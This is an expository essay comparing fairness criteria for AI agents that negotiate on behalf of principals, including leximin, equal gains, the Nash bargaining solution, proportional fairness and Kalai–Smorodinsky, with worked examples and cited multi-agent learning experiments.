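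A further confusion is that "maximin" also names a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which picks the option with the best worst case. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the rule for equity and the rule for uncertainty "two very different things" and defends the first without relying on the second. The two rules lead to different choices in the prisoner's dilemma from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. An agent that maximises its own worst case defects, because that guarantees it a payoff of 1, whereas maximising the smallest payoff in the group requires mutual cooperation.

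### Equal gains when new options appear

The economist Ehud Kalai developed the equal-gains solution as one of a family of bargaining rules in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). Under these rules, the parties start at the fallback and raise their payoffs in a fixed ratio until they can go no further. With fallback $d$ and ratio $p$, the outcome is $d + \varepsilon p$ for the largest attainable $\varepsilon$. Equal gains is the case where the ratio is 1:1.

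The main argument for these rules is *monotonicity*, the requirement that nobody end up worse off when the set of possible agreements grows and the fallback stays the same. Suppose the only concert in town is Stravinsky, and then a Bach concert is announced. The agents have a shared coin they can flip to choose between the two.

| Criterion | Only Stravinsky available | Bach also available |
|---|---|---|
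| Sum | (2, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Nash product | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |
| Equal gains | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

Under the sum and the Nash product, agent 2's principal loses from the announcement, so agent 2 has a reason to keep quiet about Bach or try to block it. Under equal gains, no agent has such a reason, because the old agreement is still attainable in the larger set and the parties can only move further out along the same line. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the idea to games in which subgroups can also make deals. They found that, given some other weak conditions, egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones.

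Equal gains also makes interim agreements harmless. If the concertgoers first settle on (1, 1) and then treat that as the new fallback, equal gains still leads to (2, 2). With the Nash product, the same interim agreement would reduce the probability of Bach from 1/2 to 1/4, so the agents could argue about what to discuss first. Ken Binmore instead defends egalitarian bargaining by appealing to what parties can sustain when they meet repeatedly.

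Monotonicity has drawbacks, though. In the table, no one benefits from the new concert under equal gains, even though agent 1's principal would love to go. Monotonicity also conflicts with full Pareto optimality. Suppose the agents can reach (2, 5) and every outcome that gives neither party more. A Pareto-optimal rule must choose (2, 5). If the best option is (5, 2) instead, the rule must choose that. If both options are available, monotonicity requires the rule to give each party at least 5, which is impossible. Kalai's solution avoids the contradiction by choosing (2, 2) in the first case, which wastes 3 units that agent 2's principal could have had without anyone losing. If the agents consider only Pareto-optimal outcomes, they recover the 3 units but lose monotonicity in cases like this.

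The equal-gains solution also depends on the units of payoff. If we halve agent 1's payoffs in the concert game, the concerts are worth (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the solution changes from always choosing Stravinsky to flipping a fair coin. Rachmilevitch (2012) explains in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions both assume that payoffs have a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay.

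### Why leximin wastes less than maximin

Suppose three agents share 12 hours of computing time. Each hour is worth one unit to whoever uses it, but agent 1 has only two hours of work to do. The smallest payoff can't exceed 2, so maximin allows (2, 2, 2), which leaves half the time idle, and also (2, 8, 2). Leximin goes on to maximize the second-smallest payoff and then the largest, which gives (2, 5, 5).

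Leximin therefore never rejects a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, Sen (1976) makes the more general point that maximin can violate the Pareto principle but leximin cannot. Rawls favoured leximin where a tie needed breaking.

### How leximin follows from its axioms

Leximin gives the worst-off party absolute priority. A gain to that party, however small, outweighs any losses to others, provided the others don't fall below it. This may look like something a designer would have to assume outright, but economists in the 1970s derived it from conditions that look milder. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, show that leximin is the only rule that meets these four:

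- *Independence*: the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the payoffs in those two outcomes.
- *Anonymity*: the ranking is impartial between the parties.
- *Strong Pareto*: if an outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, it ranks higher.
- *Equity*: suppose two outcomes differ for only two parties, and one of the two is worse off than the other in both outcomes. The outcome that is better for the worse-off party ranks higher.

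The equity condition ranks $x$ above $y$ whenever $y_i < x_i < x_j < y_j$ and everyone else has the same payoff in both. Peter Hammond introduced a slightly weaker version in 1976. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) describes his version as a generalisation of an axiom Sen proposed in 1973.

Hammond's condition is much stronger than a simple preference for equality. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) compares it with the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers from a better-off party to a worse-off one if the total stays the same and the worse-off party doesn't become the better-off one. That principle ranks (4, 7) above (1, 10). Hammond's condition also ranks (2, 3) above (1, 10), although the total falls from 11 to 5.

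An example with three agents shows how the condition leads to absolute priority. Compare (1, 10, 10) with (2, 3, 3), where agent 1 gains one unit and the other two lose seven each. The equity condition doesn't apply directly, because all three payoffs differ, but we can get there in two steps:

1. Move from (1, 10, 10) to (1.5, 3, 10). Only agents 1 and 2 are affected, and agent 1 is worse off than agent 2 throughout, so the second outcome ranks higher.
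2. Move from (1.5, 3, 10) to (2, 3, 3). Only agents 1 and 3 are affected, and agent 1 is still worse off, so the second outcome again ranks higher.

So (2, 3, 3) ranks above (1, 10, 10). The argument does not depend on the sizes of the gains and losses. With a thousand better-off agents, we could divide agent 1's gain into a thousand parts and use one part to justify each agent's loss.

To finish the proof, we sort the payoffs in each outcome from smallest to largest, which anonymity allows. If the smallest payoffs differ, steps like those above deal with every party that loses, and strong Pareto deals with any other party that gains. If the smallest payoffs are equal, we set them aside and repeat the argument with the next smallest, which is how leximin breaks ties.

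Strong Pareto also stops the rule from levelling down. Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017), in *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities*, show that Hammond's principle leads to leximin if we assume society is better off when someone gains, but to a rule they call antileximax if we assume society is better off when someone loses.

### The assumption that unaffected parties don't count

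The equity condition seems most plausible when only two people exist. Applying it to larger groups requires the further assumption, which economists call *separability*, that people with nothing at stake should not influence the choice. Sen proved that two-person equity, separability and independence together commit a group of any size to favouring its worst-off member against everyone else, even though separability looks harmless and the utilitarian sum satisfies it too. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, found similarly that, for several ideas of equity, if a society resolves every two-person conflict equitably, then under broad conditions all its choices are equitable in the same sense.

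Sen thought the step from two people to many was the least acceptable part of leximin. He asked whether it makes sense, in a community of a billion, for one person's interests to prevail over the opposing interests of everyone else. He still found the two-person condition appealing, at least when we can tell who is worse off but not by how much.

d'Aspremont and Gevers make this dependence on information precise. Suppose payoffs allow us to compare levels (who is better off) but not gains (who benefits more). Then independence, anonymity, strong Pareto and separability leave only two possibilities: the worse-off party wins every two-person conflict, or the better-off party does. Ruling out the second leaves leximin. If payoffs instead allow comparisons of gains but not of levels, the first three conditions imply the utilitarian sum. So the two rules can rest on almost the same axioms and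 differ only in which comparisons are possible. This doesn't settle the choice for AI agents, because a designer who can compare payoffs at all can probably make rough comparisons of both kinds.

### Harsanyi's attack and the replies

Harsanyi thought it absurd to give the worst-off absolute priority. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) starts with an individual choice. Someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst possible result of flying is death in a crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi concluded that people choosing principles for a society without knowing their own position in it would not use maximin either.

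He then turned to moral cases. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Maximin gives the drug to the patient with cancer, who is worse off. In a more extreme case, a very expensive treatment would slightly help one severely disabled person, but paying for it would deprive many others of higher education.

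In the last case, suppose the disabled person's payoff is 1 without the treatment and 1.01 with it. A thousand other people each have 100 without it and 50 with it. Leximin chooses the treatment, so the others lose a total of 50,000 units for the disabled person to gain 0.01.

Rawls accepted that his principle had implications of this kind. He defended them with Kant's idea that we should treat people as ends and not merely as means, which he thought ruled out sacrificing the worst-off for a larger total. Harsanyi found this forced. He argued that denying someone a resource they had no prior claim to is not using them, and that if it were, denying a thousand people an education to give one person a trivial benefit would be worse. I think Harsanyi has the better argument, at least against a rule with no limit on the ratio of losses to gains.

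Rawls had also cautioned that counterexamples prove little, since every moral theory probably fails somewhere and the question is which one comes closest overall. Harsanyi agreed that the two theories usually give similar advice, but replied that we can only compare them where they differ, and that his cases were aimed at the basic principle and not at a detail. A better answer for Rawls is that his principle applies to the basic structure of society, not to a doctor's choice of which patient to treat. Designers who apply maximin to individual negotiations can't use this answer, because they have dropped that restriction.

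Sen replied to Harsanyi's alternative with an example. Suppose an observer judges that two people's welfare would be (0, 10) under one policy and (2, 5) under another. The totals are 10 and 7, but the observer prefers the second policy because it is more equal. This observer can still satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and the numbers that represent their choices between lotteries are (0, 10) and (4, 7), which total 10 and 11. Harsanyi's theorem therefore allows a good deal of concern for the worse-off, provided that concern is built into the numbers before they are added. This supports giving the worse-off extra weight, but absolute priority needs much more support.

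In bargaining, the fallback provides some protection against Harsanyi's worst cases. If everyone keeps what they have when there is no agreement, the treatment gives each of the thousand others a gain of −50, so the equal-gains solution rejects it. Leximin on final payoffs accepts it, but the agents of those thousand people would refuse to sign. Side payments also help, as they do with the sum, because they can turn an outcome such as (1, 100) into (50.5, 50.5). The objection is strongest against a mediator that can impose outcomes but cannot arrange compensation.

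### Floors and weights

Several rules give the worst-off some priority without making it absolute. The simplest sets a floor and maximises the sum among outcomes that give everyone at least $m$. Groups in laboratory experiments have often chosen this compromise. In the concert game with a shared coin, a floor of 1 allows Bach every time, a floor of 1.5 requires a fair coin, and a floor of 2 requires Stravinsky.

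The level of a floor needs a justification, and a small change in it can reverse the decision. In the treatment example, a floor of 1 leads to rejecting the treatment, while a floor of 1.005 requires it. In *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, the criterion itself determines the floor. This criterion is sensitive to the least advantaged and to present and future generations, and the best path under it includes a minimum standard of living that constrains society for part of the time.

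*Generalised Gini* welfare uses weights instead of a cut-off. It sorts the payoffs from smallest to largest and adds them up with decreasing weights:

$$W(u) = \sum_i w_i\, u_{(i)}, \qquad u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}, \quad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0.$$

The rule is impartial because its weights belong to positions in the ranking, not to particular parties. As Siddique and colleagues note, its score also rises when everyone gains and when a Pigou–Dalton transfer is made. If the smaller payoff in the concert game has weight $w$ and the larger has $1-w$, Bach scores $4-3w$ and Stravinsky scores 2, so the rule selects Bach when $w$ is below 2/3 and Stravinsky when it is above. A shared coin smoothed this change under α-fairness but doesn't here, because this welfare function is linear as long as the same party is worse off.

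A weighted sum of payoffs, sorted from lowest to highest, approaches leximin as each weight becomes much larger than the next. Suppose three parties have whole-number payoffs from 0 to 9 and the weights are 100, 10 and 1. Then (1, 2, 9) scores 129 and (1, 3, 4) scores 134. Comparing these scores gives the same ranking as leximin, which compares the lowest payoffs first and moves to the next lowest only if they tie. If payoffs can be any real numbers, no fixed weights reproduce leximin exactly. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* reports that no numerical function represents leximin in general, but that weights of $1, \alpha, \alpha^2, \dots$ approach it as α shrinks to zero.

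Weights make the trade-off between the worst-off person and everyone else explicit. To choose the treatment in the example above, a generalised Gini rule would have to give the worst-off person more than 5,000 times the combined weight of the thousand others. α-fairness is less transparent because it chooses the treatment once α exceeds about 3.7, which doesn't look extreme.

### Computing and training for the worst-off

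Because no single score represents leximin, software usually computes it in stages. In the computing-time example, the program first finds that the smallest payoff can't be raised above 2. It then identifies the parties that can't get more than 2 without pushing someone else below 2 (here, agent 1), fixes their payoffs, and repeats the calculation for the rest. If the set of attainable payoffs is convex, this takes at most as many stages as there are parties.

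The method can get stuck when choices are indivisible. If the only options are (3, 1) and (1, 3), the smallest payoff is 1 either way, but each party gets more than 1 in one of the options, so the program has no payoff to fix. An alternative that always works is to maximise the smallest payoff, then the sum of the two smallest, then the sum of the three smallest, and so on.

Maximin gives learning agents a narrow training signal, because only improvements for the worst-off agent count. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) instead trains cooperating agents on the α-fair objective. Its training signal is a weighted sum of the agents' advantages. An agent with a lower expected return gets a larger weight, which falls as it catches up.

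*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) compares maximin with the sum in Cleanup, a game where ten agents share an orchard beside a river. Apples are worth 1 each but regrow only if the river is clean enough, and each use of the cleaning beam lowers the agent's return by 1. A language model wrote the program that controlled all ten agents. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly revised the first model's instructions and tools to improve either the total return or the worst-off agent's return. The table gives returns over 1,000 steps, averaged over two runs for each combination.

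| Model writing the program | Objective | Average return per agent | Worst-off agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sum | 320 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Maximin | 316 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sum | 312 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maximin | 257 | 179 |

When the objective was the sum, some agents cleaned all the time and ended up with large losses while the others ate. In three of the four maximin runs, the agents took turns cleaning, and in the fourth they all switched together between cleaning and eating. Maximin lowered the total by about 1% with Gemini and about 18% with Sonnet. Gallego attributes the drop with Sonnet to the model's difficulty in programming complicated rotations, so that drop may disappear with better models.

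A simpler method that revised only the prompt sometimes failed badly on the maximin objective. In one case all the agents cleaned and none ate, so they all took the same large loss. Gallego also tested Gathering, where four agents collect apples and nobody has to do unrewarded work. Maximising the total in that game gave the worst-off agent about 580, compared with an average of about 625, so a separate fairness objective would have added little.

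One program controlled every agent in these experiments, so no agent could refuse its turn at cleaning. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained self-interested agents instead. In their games, one agent leads each round and the others respond, and leading is usually an advantage. A mediator chooses the leader and tries to maximise the smallest total payoff among the agents. It keeps a record of past payoffs, so it can reward fair leaders by choosing them again. It can also threaten to transfer payoff between agents at the end.

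In their version of Chicken, a leader who drives straight gets 7 and the follower gets 2, while braking gives both 6. With the mediator, groups of two and four agents reached the highest possible minimum payoff, and they came close to it in a prisoner's dilemma. Without the threat of a final transfer, agents could still gain by defecting in the last round. The experiments show that selfish agents can learn to act fairly under a mediator. But the fair actions in these games also produce the largest total (12 rather than 9 in Chicken), so the experiments don't test whether selfish agents would accept an egalitarian outcome that lowers the total.

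## The case for the Nash bargaining solution

John Nash asked what deal self-interested parties would accept. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and are "equal in bargaining skill", and worked out what each should expect from a deal. His answer was the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal.

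In his main example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. The product is largest if Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. The other criteria would change this deal slightly:

| Criterion | Change to Nash's deal | Bill's gain | Jack's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | None | 12 | 5 |
| Sum (one of several ties) | Bill keeps the ball | 14 | 4 |
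| Equal gains | Jack keeps the knife with probability 7/8 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

Nash remarks that the payoff scales in this example are arbitrary. If we double all of Jack's payoffs, neither person's preferences change, and the same deal still maximizes the Nash product. Under the equal-gains criterion, however, Jack now keeps the knife with probability only 1/5.

### Nash's axioms and derivation

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the modern version of Nash's result. The Nash solution is the only bargaining rule that meets four conditions:

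- *Pareto optimality*: the deal is Pareto-optimal.
- *Symmetry*: if the bargaining problem is symmetric, the parties get equal payoffs.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one party's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the deal.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which Myerson also assumed: removing unchosen options doesn't change the deal.

In the concert game with a shared coin, the first three axioms are enough to determine the solution. Scale invariance lets us divide agent 1's payoffs by 3 and agent 2's by 1.5. Stravinsky becomes (2/3, 4/3) and Bach becomes (4/3, 2/3), so the game is now symmetric. The agents must therefore get equal payoffs, and the best equal payoffs they can reach are (1, 1). In the original units, these are (3, 1.5), the expected payoffs from a fair coin.

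Most bargaining problems don't become symmetric when we rescale them. Suppose there is a third concert, worth 6 to agent 1's principal and 0 to agent 2's. Nash's proof handles such cases as follows:

1. Find the attainable outcome with the largest product of gains. Rescale the payoffs so that the fallback is (0, 0) and this outcome is (1, 1). In the example, the third concert becomes (2, 0).
2. Show that no attainable outcome has a total above 2. Suppose $(1+a,\ 1+b)$ were attainable, with $a+b>0$. The parties could choose it with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and (1, 1) otherwise. The product of their expected payoffs would be $1+\varepsilon(a+b)+\varepsilon^2ab$, which is above 1 when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. But 1 is the largest attainable product.
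3. Add imaginary outcomes to make the set symmetric, without letting any total exceed 2. In the example, a fourth concert at (0, 2) does this. In the enlarged set, symmetry and Pareto optimality require (1, 1).
4. Remove the imaginary outcomes. The parties did not choose them, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the solution is still (1, 1).

As Kıbrıs explains, people can read a bargaining rule as a prediction of what negotiators will do or as a recommendation to them. Nash meant his as a prediction, and the symmetry condition expresses his assumption that the negotiators are equally skilled. Without symmetry, the other three conditions also allow rules that maximize a product with unequal weights, $\prod_i (u_i-d_i)^{p_i}$, where a larger $p_i$ represents more bargaining power.

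In Project Deal, a broken bike sold for more when the stronger model represented the seller. A weighted Nash product might predict both prices, but the unweighted product is more attractive as a recommendation because it doesn't give a principal less for having the weaker agent.

### Patient players who take turns making offers

The axioms describe the result of a negotiation but not the negotiation itself. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the negotiation as a simple game. One of two players proposes a way to divide a pie, and the other either accepts or makes a counter-offer in the next round. Rubinstein looked for *perfect* equilibria, which exclude threats that a player would not want to carry out.

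Suppose the pie loses 10% of its value with each refusal. A proposer has to offer the other player as much as that player would get by refusing and becoming the proposer. If the proposer's share is $x$, then $1-x = 0.9x$, so $x$ is about 0.526. If the pie loses only 1% per refusal, $x$ is about 0.503. The advantage of going first disappears as the loss per refusal approaches zero.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects the alternating-offers bargaining game to Nash's solution. Players may settle because they are impatient or because talks might break down. In both cases, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, provided that the payoffs and the fallback are chosen to match the reason for settling.

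In the concert game, the agents could take turns proposing a probability of Bach, with some risk after each refusal that talks end and both get 0. The equilibrium offers are:

| Risk of breakdown after a refusal | Agent 1's offer | Agent 2's offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | (4, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 10% | (3.16, 1.42) | (2.84, 1.58) |
| 1% | (3.02, 1.49) | (2.98, 1.51) |

At a 50% risk, whoever speaks first gets their favourite concert. As the risk falls, both offers approach the fair coin, because the two offers in each row have the same Nash product. If the risk is $q$, each agent offers the other $1-q$ times what the other would propose for itself, so both products contain one factor of $1-q$ and are equal. The offers lie on either side of the largest product and meet there as $q$ approaches zero.

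This is good support for the Nash solution, but it depends on details of the game. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe several variations:

- If the players are unequally patient, the outcome approaches a weighted product. A player who discounts the future at twice the other's rate gets a third of the pie.
- If each round instead costs each player a fixed amount, and the first proposer has the lower cost, that player gets the whole pie, however small the difference.
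- With three players, every division can be an equilibrium if a payoff keeps at least half its value from one round to the next.

The fixed-cost case may matter for AI agents that pay for each message they generate. The three-player case is a bigger problem for applying the Nash product to groups, because this argument for Nash's solution, unlike his axioms, does not extend to groups.

### The contractualist argument

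Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also warn that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what makes an agreement just. *Contractualism*, the view that people should live by principles they would agree to under suitable conditions, offers a way to connect their theory to justice. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply this view to AI systems in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They argue that basing decisions on agreement prevents one party from imposing its values on the rest. The agreement must make everyone better off, in expectation, than they would be under their best outside option, and must be free of deception, manipulation and coercion.

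Ideally, the parties would negotiate with perfect information and unlimited time. Levine and colleagues suggest the Nash product as one way to measure how close an outcome comes to that ideal, though they accept that others might prefer a different measure, such as total benefit. Since finding the ideal agreement is expensive, their agent chooses among cheaper methods, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation. It picks the method $m$ that maximises

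$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big],$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement that the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is party $i$'s gain from it, and $C$ is the cost of the method.

This formula subtracts a penalty from the product, which destroys scale invariance, one of the main reasons to use the product. Suppose a standing rule sends the concertgoers to Stravinsky, for a product of 4 and no penalty. A simulated negotiation would find the fair coin, for a product of 4.5, but running it carries a penalty of 0.7. The rule scores higher, 4 to 3.8. If we double agent 1's payoffs, the products become 8 and 9, and the simulation scores higher, 8.3 to 8. A designer would therefore have to fix the payoff scales before using the formula.

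Levine and colleagues also tested whether prompts could make language models reason in this way. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the collaborator who owns it is unreachable. In the easy half, following the usual rule gave the right answer, and in the hard half, breaking it would benefit everyone. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but used the most tokens. Models that followed rules used few tokens but did badly on the hard cases. Prompting the models to choose a method first gave results in between. But the researchers used the contractualist ideal to label the right answers, so the experiment shows that models can apply the ideal, not that it is correct. It also gives no reason to prefer the product over the sum, because the hard cases depend on whether everyone benefits, not on how to divide the benefit.

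Real agreements often differ considerably from the Nash solution. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) notes that human negotiators anchor on first offers and often accept early deals when better ones are available. AI models that learn from records of human negotiations copy these habits. Singh and colleagues built a system that steers its proposals towards the Nash solution. Its "Nash efficiency", a measure of closeness to that solution, was 99% on synthetic problems but 89% and 54% on two sets of human negotiations. So the contractualist argument has to appeal to what people would agree to if they bargained much better than they do.

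The case for the Nash bargaining solution also has to specify when the concertgoers bargain. If they don't yet know their roles, they would agree to maximise the sum of their utilities, as in the example of Myerson's timing effect.

### Proportional fairness

Network engineers arrived at the same criterion when they needed to divide capacity among users. They call an allocation *proportionally fair* if no change to it produces percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. If $u_i^*$ is party $i$'s payoff in the fair allocation and $u_i$ is its payoff in any other, then

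$$\sum_i \frac{u_i-u_i^*}{u_i^*} \le 0.$$

In the concert game, moving from the fair coin to Bach raises agent 1's payoff by a third and lowers agent 2's by a third, so the changes cancel. Moving to Stravinsky does the reverse. In Nash's barter example, returning the knife would reduce Bill's gain by 50% and increase Jack's by only 40%.

A small change in $\log u_i$ equals the proportional change in $u_i$, so a proportionally fair allocation maximises the sum of the logarithms. This criterion is α-fairness at α = 1, and it matches the Nash solution if payoffs are measured from the fallback. It is also scale invariant, because proportional changes don't depend on the units of $u_i$.

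The equivalence holds only if the parties can mix outcomes. If they can't flip a coin to choose between the two concerts, the concerts still have the same Nash product, but neither is proportionally fair, because switching from either one to the other doubles one party's payoff and halves the other's, so the percentage changes sum to +50%.

### Logarithms in social dilemmas

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use proportional fairness to make agents cooperate. In their two-player games, each player gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus $w$ times the logarithm of the other's. An agent whose partner cooperates will then cooperate too if

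$$(1+w)\log R \ \ge\ \log T + w\log S, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w \ \ge\ \frac{\log T-\log R}{\log R-\log S}.$$

For $T=5$, $R=3$ and $S=1$, the threshold is about 0.47. With plain payoffs it would be $(T-R)/(R-S) = 1$, so each agent would have to care about the other as much as about itself. Logarithms lower the threshold because defecting raises one payoff from 3 to 5 but cuts the other from 3 to 1, a much larger proportional change. This example slightly favors logarithms, because the total payoff is 6 whether one or both players cooperate. Xu and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma requires mutual cooperation to have the higher total, which would bring the plain threshold below 1.

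The threshold also guarantees only that mutual cooperation is *an* equilibrium. If $P=2$, mutual defection can be one as well:

| Agents maximise | Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if | Mutual defection is an equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of payoffs | $w \ge 1$ | $w \le 0.33$ |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | $w \ge 0.47$ | $w \le 0.76$ |

With logarithms and a weight of 0.5, the agents could settle on either cooperation or defection. Taking logarithms makes cooperation easier to sustain but defection harder to escape, because the first agent to cooperate suffers a large proportional loss.

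Logarithms also require positive payoffs, so the result depends on where we set zero. If we add 10 to every payoff in the example, the players face the same choices, but the threshold rises from 0.47 to 0.86. If we lower $S$ towards zero instead, the threshold falls towards zero. Bargaining theory would measure payoffs from the fallback, but the natural fallback here is mutual defection. A lone cooperator does worse than that, so its gain is negative and has no logarithm. The follow-up paper, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, adds a constant to each agent's expected return to keep it positive. A larger constant makes the objective behave more like the plain sum.

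Xu and colleagues then trained seven agents in a version of Cleanup, the game of apples and a polluted river. Agents got a reward only for harvesting apples. With $w=1$, all seven had the same goal, which was to maximize either the sum of expected returns or the sum of their logarithms. The agents trained on logarithms ended up harvesting about 120 apples per episode, shared fairly evenly. Those trained on the sum harvested about 40, nearly all of which went to two agents. Their Gini coefficient was about 0.8, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and values close to 1 indicate extreme inequality.

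This result can't show that the sum is a worse criterion, because the agents trained to maximise the total failed to learn their task and got a third of what the others did. Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on the sum is rewarded for others' harvests whatever it does, so it has trouble learning which of its own actions help. The logarithmic objective reduces this effect by dividing each agent's part of the training signal by that agent's expected return.

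Training on logarithms may therefore be useful even to a designer who only wants a high total. The follow-up paper also reports higher totals than with the standard objective when using more recent algorithms, both in Cleanup and in a second game. Among agents trained on logarithms, however, those with $w=0.7$ harvested the most, and those that cared equally about everyone ($w=1$) harvested the least. Xu and colleagues have no proof that their method converges, and the apples in their experiments grew back too quickly to be really scarce.

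### Risk aversion

One objection to the Nash solution is that a party gets less if it is more afraid of losing the deal. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over the country's tariff $t$ on EU goods. If there is no deal, both get 0. If the payoffs are $1-t$ for the EU and $t$ for the country, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the country is risk-averse and its payoff is $\sqrt{t}$, the tariff falls to 1/3.

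This is plausible as a prediction, because a party that fears a breakdown will concede more, but it is harder to defend as a standard of fairness. People are often risk-averse because they have little to fall back on. Other criteria have the same problem to different degrees. Equalizing gains gives the risk-averse country a tariff of 0.38, and maximizing the sum of gains gives it only 0.25.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

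Another objection is that a party can lose when its options improve. Suppose two parties can agree on payoffs of (0, 100), (100, 0), (75, 75) or any mixture of these, and get (0, 0) if they don't agree. The Nash solution is (75, 75). Now add the option (100, 70). For any payoff that party 1 might demand, party 2 can get at least as much as before, and often more. But the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), so party 2 loses 5.

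To avoid this, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed giving each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Here each party could get at most 100, with or without the new option, so the rule gives them equal payoffs, which rise from 75 to about 77 each when the option is added.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with *individual monotonicity*: a party must not end up worse off when the set of options grows, as long as the other party's best possible payoff stays the same. For two parties, it is the only rule that satisfies this condition and Nash's other three. The proof runs in the opposite direction to Nash's, starting from a small symmetric set, where the solution is obvious, and then adding the remaining options, which can't make either party worse off.

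The guarantee doesn't apply when the Bach concert is added to the programme alongside Stravinsky, because the addition raises the best payoff for agent 1's principal from 2 to 4. The payoff for agent 2's principal then falls from 2 to 1.5, the same drop as under the Nash solution.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also lets options that nobody uses affect the deal. Suppose the third concert, worth (6, 0), is available again. The Nash solution is still the fair coin. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, agent 1's best possible payoff rises from 4 to 6, which moves the outcome from (3, 1.5) to (3.6, 1.2). The agents can reach that outcome by choosing Bach 80% of the time and never attending the third concert. An agent that follows this rule therefore has a reason to search for options that are very good for its own principal, even if the other side would never accept them.

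The philosopher David Gauthier used a similar principle in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He measured each party's concession as the share it gives up of the most it could have gained, and tried to make the largest concession as small as possible. With two parties, this gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. At the fair coin, agent 1 gives up 1 out of a possible 4 and agent 2 gives up 0.5 out of 2, so both concede a quarter. Gauthier's principle has the same weakness as Kalai and Smorodinsky's, since adding an extravagant option for one party makes any given outcome count as a larger concession by that party.

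### Unequal fallbacks

The Nash solution also favors people who already have an advantage. If two people divide $100 and value money equally, they get $50 each when both would otherwise have nothing. If one of them would have $60 without a deal, that person gets $80 and the other gets $20. Equal gains and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution give the same result. In the concert game, if an evening alone is worth 1 to agent 1's principal, the Nash solution chooses Bach with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. Agents therefore have a reason to improve or exaggerate their fallbacks.

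Gauthier's answer was to exclude from a party's fallback any advantage it gained by making the other party worse off. This rules out extortion, as does Levine and colleagues' condition that agreements be free of coercion. But neither condition does much about inequality whose causes are innocent or can't be traced.

The theory of alternating offers removes part of the problem differently. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish what a party gets while talks are stalled from what it could get by walking away. The payoff during stalled talks is the proper fallback when the parties settle to avoid delay, while the payoff from walking away matters only if it is better than the deal the party would get anyway. Agent 1's principal expects 3 from the fair coin, so leaving for an evening worth 1 is not a credible threat, and the agents should still toss a fair coin. If the evening were worth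 3.2, agent 2 would have to offer 3.2 and keep 1.4.

Levine and colleagues instead require each party to do better than its best outside option. This is a sensible minimum for any voluntary agreement. But a designer who also measures each party's gains relative to that option will often give the party with the better outside option more than it could have won by bargaining.

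## The case against giving agents one impartial criterion

The criteria discussed so far treat both sides of a deal alike. Someone selling a house would not expect their own broker to do so. If the buyer were willing to pay another $20,000, a broker who maximised the sum of both sides' gains would have no reason to ask for it. Many people therefore think that an agent should take its principal's side and that others should be responsible for impartiality. Others object to using a *single* criterion, either because what is fair depends on the setting or because nobody knows which criterion is right.

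### Agents as loyal representatives

Lawyers and brokers may not lie for clients or help them break the law, but they don't have to ask whether their clients deserve to win. Judges, regulators and tax authorities are responsible for fairness instead. Rawls's theory is compatible with this division of labour because it applies to the basic structure of society, not to individual bargains.

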